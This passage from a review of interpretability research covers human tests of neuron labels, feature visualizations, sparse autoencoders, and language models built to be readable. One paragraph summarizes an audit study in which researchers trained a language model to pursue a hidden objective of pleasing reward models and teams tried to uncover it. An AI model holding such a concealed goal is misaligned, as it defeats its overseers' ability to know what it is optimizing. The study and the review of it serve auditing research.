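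These graphs are only partly interpretable. Each template has an average of 4,576 patterns, with about 136 candidate units for each pattern, so parsing one sheep's head produces a tree with thousands of leaves. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed a recognizable head from the selected patterns, but a person named only the head and its templates. A pattern may correspond to the corner of the nose, or to part of the neck next to the head.

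### Can people tell what a unit responds to?

Researchers picked out the car and curve neurons as examples, and these may be unusually clear. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested randomly selected units from nine networks. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then judged which of two new photographs activated it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

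When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks ranged from 7 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million, but neither more parameters nor more training images helped. People did slightly worse with the newer designs than with GoogLeNet.

The 80% accuracy also depended on using easy new photographs, the ones that activated the unit most and least in the entire collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with photographs from the 99th percentile of activation, which are still very strong examples, accuracy dropped sharply. People had learned to recognize a unit's most extreme images, which told them much less about its usual behavior.

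The task has another weakness. If the nine weakly activating images all show corn, for example, a participant can rule out a new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. To measure this effect, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's range. Participants should then have had to guess, but they were still right 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% of the time for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original test, with 83% to ViT-B/32's 80%, but ViT-B/32 is ahead when these baselines are subtracted. Small differences between networks in the original study are therefore hard to interpret.

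*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic measures of how clear a unit's example images look and how many different things they seem to show. Common vision networks score very differently on these measures, and vision transformers usually score low. Automatic measures are much cheaper than human tests, which Zimmermann and colleagues estimated would cost about $25,000 for all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units.

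### Pictures that mislead

Researchers often illustrate a unit with a feature visualization instead of photographs. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step until the unit responds as strongly as possible. The resulting images can show wheels or dog snouts among swirls of color. In Zimmermann and colleagues' study, people learned less from these images than from photographs for every network on which both were tested.

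Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether InceptionV1 processes a visualization in the same way as a photograph. They used visualizations of units in the last layer, because each of these units stands for a known class. If the network processes a visualization of "cat" like a photograph, the visualization should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as cat photographs do. They set the similarity between activations for two photographs of the same class at 1 and for photographs of different classes at 0. The visualizations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network, so the activations for a visualization of "cat" were no closer to those for cat photographs than the activations for airplane photographs were. The similarity rose only in the last third. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it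 so that its visualizations show almost anything, while barely affecting how it classifies photographs.

They also proved a more general limit. For neural networks in general, someone who knows only the inputs with the highest and lowest responses has no guarantee of predicting other responses better than by always guessing the midpoint. For example, suppose a unit responds only to brightness, x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a perfect visualization shows that its response is lowest, at 0, when x = 0 and highest, at 1, when x = 1. Both x and x²⁰ fit this visualization, but at a brightness of 0.8 the first gives 0.8 and the second gives 0.01. Better predictions can be guaranteed under very strong assumptions, such as that the response is a straight line in one variable. A template in an image grammar avoids this problem because it comes with a rule that scores every possible patch.

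These results matter for the car circuit because Olah and colleagues used visualizations to identify and label neurons in the same network. They also used other evidence, and they recommend checking the visualizations against photographs. Olah describes the pictures as suggestive names that provide some evidence. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

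### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by finding features in combinations of neurons. Its encoder turns a layer's activations, x, into a long list of feature strengths, fᵢ, none of which can be negative. Its decoder has a learned direction of length 1, dᵢ, for each feature, and it rebuilds the activations by adding these up:

x̂ = Σ fᵢ dᵢ

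Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimize

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4 whenever a car appears, and λ is 0.1. A dictionary with one direction per neuron can reconstruct these activations exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 0.7. A dictionary with the single direction (0.6, 0.8) can also reconstruct them exactly, with a strength of 5 and a penalty of 0.5. Training therefore favors the second dictionary, and an auditor could label its direction "car". The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly inaccurate. Reducing the strength from 5 to 4.95 raises the squared error from 0 to 0.0025 but lowers the penalty to 0.495, so the total falls from 0.5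 to 0.4975.

Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest features for each input. Both designs favor a short description of the activations. As with DreamCoder's library, the shortest description need not consist of concepts that people have words for.

### Testing the features of six vision networks

Colin and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to the final layer of six vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small patches. For most of the networks, the autoencoder could use 38 features per patch from a dictionary of 7,680. The researchers then tested the features that mattered most to the network's classification of a varied set of photographs.

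To avoid the problem of elimination, they asked participants to click where a feature should fire in a new photograph. Participants first saw nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, heatmaps of where it fired in them, and a feature visualization. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The table also shows how much of the variance in the activations each autoencoder reproduced, and how many of its features reappeared when training started from a different random seed.

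| Network | Training | Clicking score | Variance reproduced | Features that reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 72% | 80% |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 71% | 65% |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 73% | 50% |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 82% | 51% |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 90% | 77% |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 80% | 84% |

People could locate the features of every network much better than chance. But the four general-purpose networks, which many other systems are built on, all scored below ViT-B, a conventional classifier of the same size. In a separate task, people wrote short descriptions of the features, and different people's descriptions of the same feature were also most alike for ViT-B.

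People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although these features had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between descriptions. An auditor who asks users whether a feature seems clear could therefore be misled.

The clicking score is also limited because the heatmap that defines the right answer is itself an estimate of where the feature fires. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's score fell from 86.0 to 73.8 and SigLIP's from 71.4 to 57.8. ViT-B still came first, but DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S.

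Features that fired in small, well-defined regions were easier for people to locate and describe. This might help explain why DINOv3 scored higher than DINOv2, since its training explicitly encourages local features. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern among single units and found no reliable one. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a network's accuracy is unrelated to how readable its features are, but six networks are too few to establish this, because only a very strong correlation would be detectable.

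### Concepts that do not add up

In a grammar, a rule specifies how "red" and "sphere" combine into "red sphere". Recovered features may not combine so easily. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, tested this on CLIP, whose training matches images with captions. A representation R is compositional in their sense if, for some positive weights a and b,

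R(red sphere) = a R(red) + b R(sphere)

They first averaged CLIP's output over labeled images of all red objects, all spheres and so on, to find the best available direction for each concept. They then measured how well an image's scores for two simple concepts predicted the combination. The mean average precision, where 1 is perfect, was 1.00 for simple colored solids and 0.81 for the color and size of birds. CLIP therefore represents these combinations in a largely additive way.

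Methods that look for concepts without labels often missed this structure. On the birds, five existing methods scored between 0.51 and 0.66, compared with 0.45 for random directions. One of them found a direction for white birds and another for small birds, but adding the two did not pick out small white birds. On the colored solids, one method's directions separated images with a concept from images without it well, but the method scored only 0.78 for combinations.

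Stein and colleagues noticed that directions for different attributes, such as color and shape, were nearly at right angles, while directions for different colors were not. Their method searches for one attribute at a time by finding a part of the space where the images form clear clusters. It treats each cluster as a concept, removes that part of the space and searches what is left. This scored a perfect 1.00 on the solids. On the birds it scored 0.65, slightly below the 0.66 of principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. The method relies on an attribute dividing images into distinct groups, which is probably harder for the sizes of real birds than for three colors of computer-drawn solids.

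### Unstable features and missing variance

The last two columns of the vision network table show two known faults of sparse autoencoders. For CLIP and DINOv3, only about half of the features reappeared when Colin and colleagues changed the random seed. Even this count is lenient, because they counted two features as the same if their directions were less than 60 degrees apart.

Leaving out the unstable features changed a network's clicking score by at most 3.3 points, so features that did not reappear were about as readable as those that did. A readable feature may therefore reflect only one of several ways to divide up the same activations. DINOv2 had the most stable features but the lowest clicking score.

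The other fault is that the features leave out part of the activations. For ViT-B, the reconstruction misses 28% of the variance. Some of this may be noise, but it could also include information that the classifier uses and no feature label describes.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found that even small changes to the training images could alter a dictionary significantly. Older methods of learning a dictionary were more stable but reproduced the activations less accurately. Their remedy is to require every direction to be a weighted average of real activations:

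dᵢ = Σ wₙ aₙ, with every wₙ at least 0 and Σ wₙ = 1

Here aₙ is the network's activation for the n-th sample. If the only activations were (1, 0) and (0, 1), a direction could be (0.5, 0.5) but not (2, −1). An ordinary autoencoder can learn directions that lie where there are no data, and these directions can differ between training runs. The archetypal constraint reduces this instability and can be added to existing designs, but it does not ensure that a direction has a single meaning. For example, an average of the activations for wheels and for the road beneath them would satisfy the constraint and might reappear in every run.

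### Evidence from language models

Most work on sparse autoencoders concerns language models, and its results do not necessarily carry over to images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives an example of the hierarchies that researchers hope to find in language models. When a model processes a sentence about Michael Jordan, one feature may represent the player and another sport. Together they can activate a later feature for discussions of basketball, much as windows and wheels activate the car neuron.

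A general feature can also stay off for some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature represents them instead. Researchers call this absorption. Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents words that begin with S, and (0, 1) represents whatever else is distinctive about the word "short". The activations for "short" are then (1, 1). The autoencoder can produce them using both features at strength 1, for a total of 2, or using a single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) at strength 1.41, which has a smaller penalty. It may therefore learn a feature for "short" that includes the initial S, and the feature for "begins with S" stays off for that word. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes absorption in language models.

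An auditor who sees the general feature fire on "snake", "silver" and "seven" could reasonably label it "begins with S", but the label would be wrong for "short", where the feature doesn't fire. In an image network, a "wheel" feature could similarly fail to fire on bicycle wheels.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed a hierarchical remedy for absorption in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They train several dictionaries of increasing size, each containing all the smaller ones, and every dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself. For example, the smallest might contain the feature for "begins with S" but not the one for "short". Its remaining error on "short" is then 1 if the general feature is on and 2 if it is off, so the reconstruction loss now penalizes turning it off. In their tests on language models, this reduced absorption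 but made reconstruction slightly less accurate.

In the best-known audit to use sparse autoencoders, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They also taught it false beliefs about what reward models prefer. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams discovered it using a mix of sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and analysis of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not.

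This is good evidence that access to a model's internals and training data can help an auditor. It is weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders in particular help, because the successful teams had other tools too. The teams also knew there was something to find, which auditors can rarely be sure of in a real audit.

### Comparing the two routes directly

Zimmermann and colleagues and Colin and colleagues tested only ordinary trained networks, so their scores can't show whether people would find the parts of a compositional model easier to understand. A fair comparison would give the same people the same task with both kinds of model. The closest comparisons use automated measures instead. Zhang and colleagues compared the deformable part model with other models on accuracy. In the developers' own tests, the kernels in CompositionalNets matched named vehicle parts more often than the backbone's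 units did.

Colin and colleagues' clicking task would be fairly easy to adapt. Participants could see images that match a CompositionalNet's "wheel" kernel and click where the kernel should match in a new photograph, then do the same for a sparse autoencoder's feature from the same backbone. Researchers would need a common definition of the correct region for scoring. They would also need to select the kernel and the feature by the same rule, such as their effect on the classification, because a hand-picked kernel would probably beat a random feature. In a further task, participants could predict how removing the part would affect the label, which would test more than recognition.

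### Auditing recovered features

People name a recovered feature after training, so the name's reliability depends on how hard someone has tried to disprove it. The curve detectors passed demanding tests. For most units, the label is a guess based on the images that activate them most, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that people's understanding of units from such images is weakest beyond the easy cases. For example, an auditor who tried only cat photographs would never learn that the neuron for cat faces also responds to the fronts of cars.

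The weights of a circuit are part of the computation that produces the answer, so researchers can test an explanation by changing the network. When researchers removed a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks from InceptionV1, the network began to misclassify right-facing animals, as expected from the proposed circuit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka distinguish such interventions from methods that only observe a network. A sparse autoencoder explains a network less directly because its features come from a separate network.

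Some features recur across different network designs. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four families of image classifier, along with detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal, and it covers only simple features. Researchers disagree about how much recurrence matters. Sawant and Krejčí write that efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed if similar networks did not form similar circuits. Olah and colleagues think the research could continue but would have to concentrate on a few important models. Recurrence also matters to an auditor who needs to approve each new version of a model, because labels from the old version may not apply to the new one.

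Much remains unexplained even in InceptionV1, the network that researchers have studied most closely. In 2020 Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. They therefore understood the later layers, which are closer to the final classification, least well.

The exercises so far have been better at finding problems than at repairing them. Removing the head detector damaged the network in a way that confirmed an explanation, and the hidden-objective teams had to find an objective, not remove it. Superposition makes repairs harder. Suppose a network mistakes delivery vans for ambulances, and an engineer wants to weaken its car feature in the layer where dog neurons carry it. Turning those neurons down would also impair the network's recognition of dogs. Subtracting only the car direction would be more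 precise, but in the example with three features and two neurons, it would still affect the other two features because their directions overlap with the car's.

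## Proposals to build readable structure into large language models

If engineers cannot separate the features of a trained network, they could instead train a network that keeps them separate from the start. To affect the AI systems now in wide use, this approach has to work in large language models, which produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words). The grammars, stroke programs and slot models built so far each describe a narrow kind of data, but a language model has to handle tax law, recipes and computer code. No one has a list of parts and rules that covers them all. Researchers have therefore proposed more limited kinds of readable structure, and a few have trained language models that contain it.

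### Readable checkpoints during inference

Language models increasingly act as agents, so a mistake can lead to a wrong payment or medical decision before anyone explains it. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Xiaocong Yang (2026) therefore wants explanations to be available while the model is still computing. Yang says a model has generative interpretability if each inference pass (the computation behind one unit of output, such as a token) contains intermediate checkpoints that a person can read without extra tools, and if changing a checkpoint changes everything computed from it.

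"Generative" means something different here than in "compositional generative model". Yang's condition concerns what a person can read while the model produces an output, so even a discriminative classifier could meet it.

Yang's example is a system that handles a customer's refund request, with a checkpoint at the refund amount because that is where a mistake costs the company money. Suppose a customer returns a $40 kettle and the system fills in the amount as $400. A person or an automatic limit can change the number to $40, and the later steps then have to use it. (The kettle and the prices are invented.)

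Yang argues that weaker requirements would not allow this. Tools that analyze a completed pass find the error only after the output exists. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out its steps before answering, but each step is the output of completed passes. A reader can reject a bad step and still not know which computation caused it, and the text may not reflect that computation. A concept bottleneck has one readable layer, which might show the $400 but not whether the system misread the receipt or misapplied the refund policy.

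Yang also supports the demand for several checkpoints with a theorem that any efficiently computable function can be built from simpler functions with few inputs each. The theorem is not enough to justify the demand, because it shows that a computation can be divided into small steps, but not that a person would understand them or that an audit has to cover more than one.

Yang rejects the stronger requirement that the whole network be readable, because of superposition. A layer with d neurons has only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d. If every direction had to carry a single clean meaning, the network could represent far fewer concepts. Yang would therefore put symbols at a few important points and leave the rest unchanged.

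The paper reports no experiment, and Yang acknowledges serious obstacles. No existing set of symbols is as broad as a language model's knowledge. Yang cites the Cyc project, which set out to build a universal set in the 1980s, as evidence that experts cannot do this by hand, and suggests merging the many existing specialized systems. Most neurosymbolic models also follow a fixed workflow for a single task, and nobody has a general rule for deciding which knowledge belongs in symbols and which in a network.

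Even a working version would be subject to reasoning shortcuts. An auditor can check a refund amount against a receipt, but the accuracy of a field such as "item arrived damaged" depends on the network that filled it in.

### Labels that must match what the parts do

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give a formal condition that could expose a badly labeled field. They describe a model as a diagram of boxes and wires, together with the function that each box computes. An auditor can explain a box by its place in the diagram, or by running it and describing what it does. The two explanations have to agree:

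label of the box = description of the function the box computes

Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes, because both routes lead to the same result.

Suppose a model names an animal and its color, and the auditor has labeled one box "animal" and the other "color". The auditor gives the color box the inputs for a brown dog and a brown cat. If the box's output differs between the two, the label is wrong, even if the complete model names every animal and color correctly. Gauderis and colleagues also require the explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each box's function within a chosen tolerance, because otherwise "a mathematical function" would be a valid label for every box.

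Many explanations can meet these conditions, so the paper proposes choosing the one with the shortest total description. Its worked example is an animal-and-color model with 64 inputs and four outputs. Describing each weight takes 8 bits, and describing each box or wire takes 16.

| Way of describing the model | Weights | Boxes and wires | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
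| Color box also reads the animal pathway | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| Separate pathways | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

The last of the three descriptions is the shortest and easiest to read, but it is valid only if the connection it leaves out made no real difference to the model's answers.

A shorter description can also be less informative. The animal pathway has two steps, and multiplying them into one would reduce the total to 1,136 bits but hide a step that the model performs. Gauderis and colleagues accept that compression can make parts harder to understand, and they count a new description as better only if the bits it saves outweigh that added difficulty. The difficulty depends on the reader, although a computer can count the bits. They do not test the framework on a trained network.

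### Transformers with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) made a transformer, the standard design for language models, easier to read by removing most of its connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with few connections is less able to take part in many unrelated computations.

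The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm removed as many units as it could while keeping the error below a set limit. The remaining circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has only nine connections. A "quote detector" neuron responds to any opening quote, while a "quote type" neuron is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the detector to find the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. The sign of the copied value determines which mark the model writes.

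Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a cutoff. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cutoff is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among ten tokens has an average of 0.20, so the model closes both. With the same two brackets among 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.10, and the model should wrongly write a single bracket. The researchers predicted this kind of error from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability, so the prediction was useful beyond the network they had analyzed.

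Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability. The researchers have also struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. In a small test, they changed the quote type in the sparse model and translated the change into a four-layer dense model, which became much more likely to write the other quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

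*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks at single weights instead of circuits. In the sparse models it tested, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

### A language model with 33,732 labels

The company Guide Labs kept a dense network and added a readable layer near its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting model, Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It fills in blocks of 64 hidden tokens instead of always writing from left to right.

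Steerling is a concept bottleneck model, but it needed far more concepts than concept bottleneck models for images do. The researchers therefore had a language model tag 44 million passages of text, and they grouped about 500 million tags into 33,732 labels for topics, tone and other properties of text. A smaller model applied these labels to the training data.

Just before Steerling chooses a token, its concept module splits the network's internal state, h, into three vectors:

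h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts are the labeled ones. The unknown concepts, of which there are three times as many, are learned without labels. The remainder is what neither set captures. Because the last layer is linear, the score for any token is the sum of the contributions from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the remainder. An auditor can divide the first two contributions further into individual concepts.

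Suppose the token is "oven", and the known concepts, which have names, add 3 to its score, the unknown concepts 5 and the remainder 2. Madsen and colleagues' measure of concept contribution would be (3 + 5) / 10, or 80%, although the known concepts supply only 30%. The measured figure for the final version of Steerling was 89%. It also includes the unknown concepts, so it doesn't measure the share of the model's output that people can understand.

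The table compares average benchmark scores, in percent, for Steerling and five open models of similar size. The models in the last column had further training to follow instructions and were evaluated on a different set of tests.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
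| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call Steerling competitive because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing. That is fair for the first column, but in the second, Steerling is 18 to 22 points behind the three strongest models. The models were also trained on different data, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from the concept module.

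A better-controlled experiment compared smaller models with and without the module, using the same training data and a wide range of compute. The fitted curves suggest that the module reduces performance modestly and that this loss does not grow with scale. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4% in Steerling. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, its unusually large share of the smallest models exaggerates how quickly the design improves with scale. Even a much shorter list of concepts adds substantially to a small model's size. In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a Steerling-style design with 623 concepts has 6.07 million parameters, compared with 4.21 million for the plain language model.

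### Other readable designs

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys other ways to make a language model's computation readable. A Backpack language model gives each word several fixed "sense vectors", so "bank" might have one for money and another for rivers. It predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors, and a person can edit one sense without retraining the model. Gao and colleagues warn that a sum may not capture how senses interact. For example, "not bad" means more than "not" plus "bad".

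Codebook Features uses no labels. It forces the network's internal states to be combinations of a few entries from a learned list, and people then work out what the entries represent. CoCoMix takes concepts from a sparse autoencoder and trains a new language model to predict them along with the next token. It therefore depends on the quality of the autoencoder's features, which can be unstable.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each input to only a few of them. Some recent versions have hundreds of thousands of tiny experts, in the hope that each will specialize in one thing, though training can leave some experts overloaded and others unused. According to the survey, researchers have tested most readable designs only at small or moderate sizes. Researchers also tend to measure sparsity or modularity, neither of which shows that a part has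 a clear meaning.

### The objection from scale

Hand-built structure has tended to be outperformed by general learning as data and computing power grew. Ordinary networks overtook the Recursive Cortical Network at solving CAPTCHAs and overtook CompositionalNets at recognizing partly hidden objects. A critic could expect them to overtake readable language models too, especially since Cyc was also an attempt to write down general knowledge in advance.

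Madsen and colleagues can reply that Steerling imposes much less structure than a grammar does. People did not write rules for its concepts, and ordinary training shaped the backbone that holds about 96% of its parameters. Their scaling experiment supports this reply, at least up to 8 billion parameters. But the structure may need little extra computing partly because there is so little of it. Steerling's readable layer comes after nearly all the computation, whereas a weight-sparse transformer exposes every connection, which takes at least 100 times the computing. Larger sparse models offer a better balance between ability and readability, but the results so far suggest that a detailed account of a model takes much more computing than a list of topics.

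Another objection is that most knowledge has no short symbolic form. Yang contrasts a rule for checking computer code, where a small departure is wrong, with the judgment that two words are near-synonyms, which is a matter of degree. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called this looser kind of similarity "family resemblance". Yang proposes leaving such knowledge to neural networks. A compromise may be possible, as in Steerling, where a concept such as "sarcasm" can have a name and a learned direction without a definition. The reader then knows the concept's name but not how the network recognizes it.

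Gauderis and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite the theorem about dividing computations into small functions and a conjecture called explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand most of the important behavior of a capable system. But there could still be billions of these functions, and none has to correspond to an idea that people have. Gauderis and colleagues add that if a model has no simpler description, the failure to compress it will reveal this. That seems too strong, because a search can also fail when a simpler description exists. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues themselves allow that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

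### Auditing the language models built so far

Steerling's names fit the text they came from fairly well. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people saw words unusually common in passages with a given label. They rated the library's names at 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. In an earlier stage with 100 concepts, however, only 55% of responses said the words formed a recognizable concept. Neither test examined Steerling's internals, so the researchers also had a language model compare each concept's name with the tokens its direction promotes most. The average match was 3.81 out of 5. In the sparse transformers, the quote neurons have clear roles on the quote task, but some units in these circuits also respond to other things in ordinary code.

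There is strong evidence that the sparse circuits are faithful. When the researchers froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, the model could still do the task, and when they removed the circuit, performance became much worse. Steerling's three parts always add up exactly to the original internal state, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The exact sum is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. If the module failed to detect "baking" in a recipe, the remainder would contain that information and the model would still write "oven". Randomly dropping parts of the remainder during training encourages the network to use its concepts, but the remainder is always present in normal use.

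Because Steerling's library is fixed, every training run would use the same names, but the runs might use them differently, since the unknown concepts and the remainder can absorb whatever the named ones miss. The division between known and unknown concepts also shifted during training. The researchers' measure of their overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the middle stage, then rose to 2.86 after instruction training. The bracket error that sparse transformers share with dense models suggests that different networks can learn similar methods, but one shared error is limited evidence.

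Both approaches have narrow coverage. The OpenAI researchers spent about a day on each of three tasks, working through the circuits by hand. The quote circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Steerling can list concepts for any text it writes, but up to 128 of the 160 concepts behind each token have no name, and the list does not show how the backbone detected any of them.

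Madsen and colleagues tested correction by pushing Steerling toward a chosen concept and scoring the text for both relevance and quality. After the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts did not respond at any strength. Training the model to respond to such edits raised the combined score from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, but describing the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 with the earlier version. Subtracting the direction for academic and commercial publishing also made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely, which the researchers fixed by lowering only the scores of words that the concept promotes. The bracket circuit allowed researchers to predict an error, which they used to fool the model rather than to repair it.
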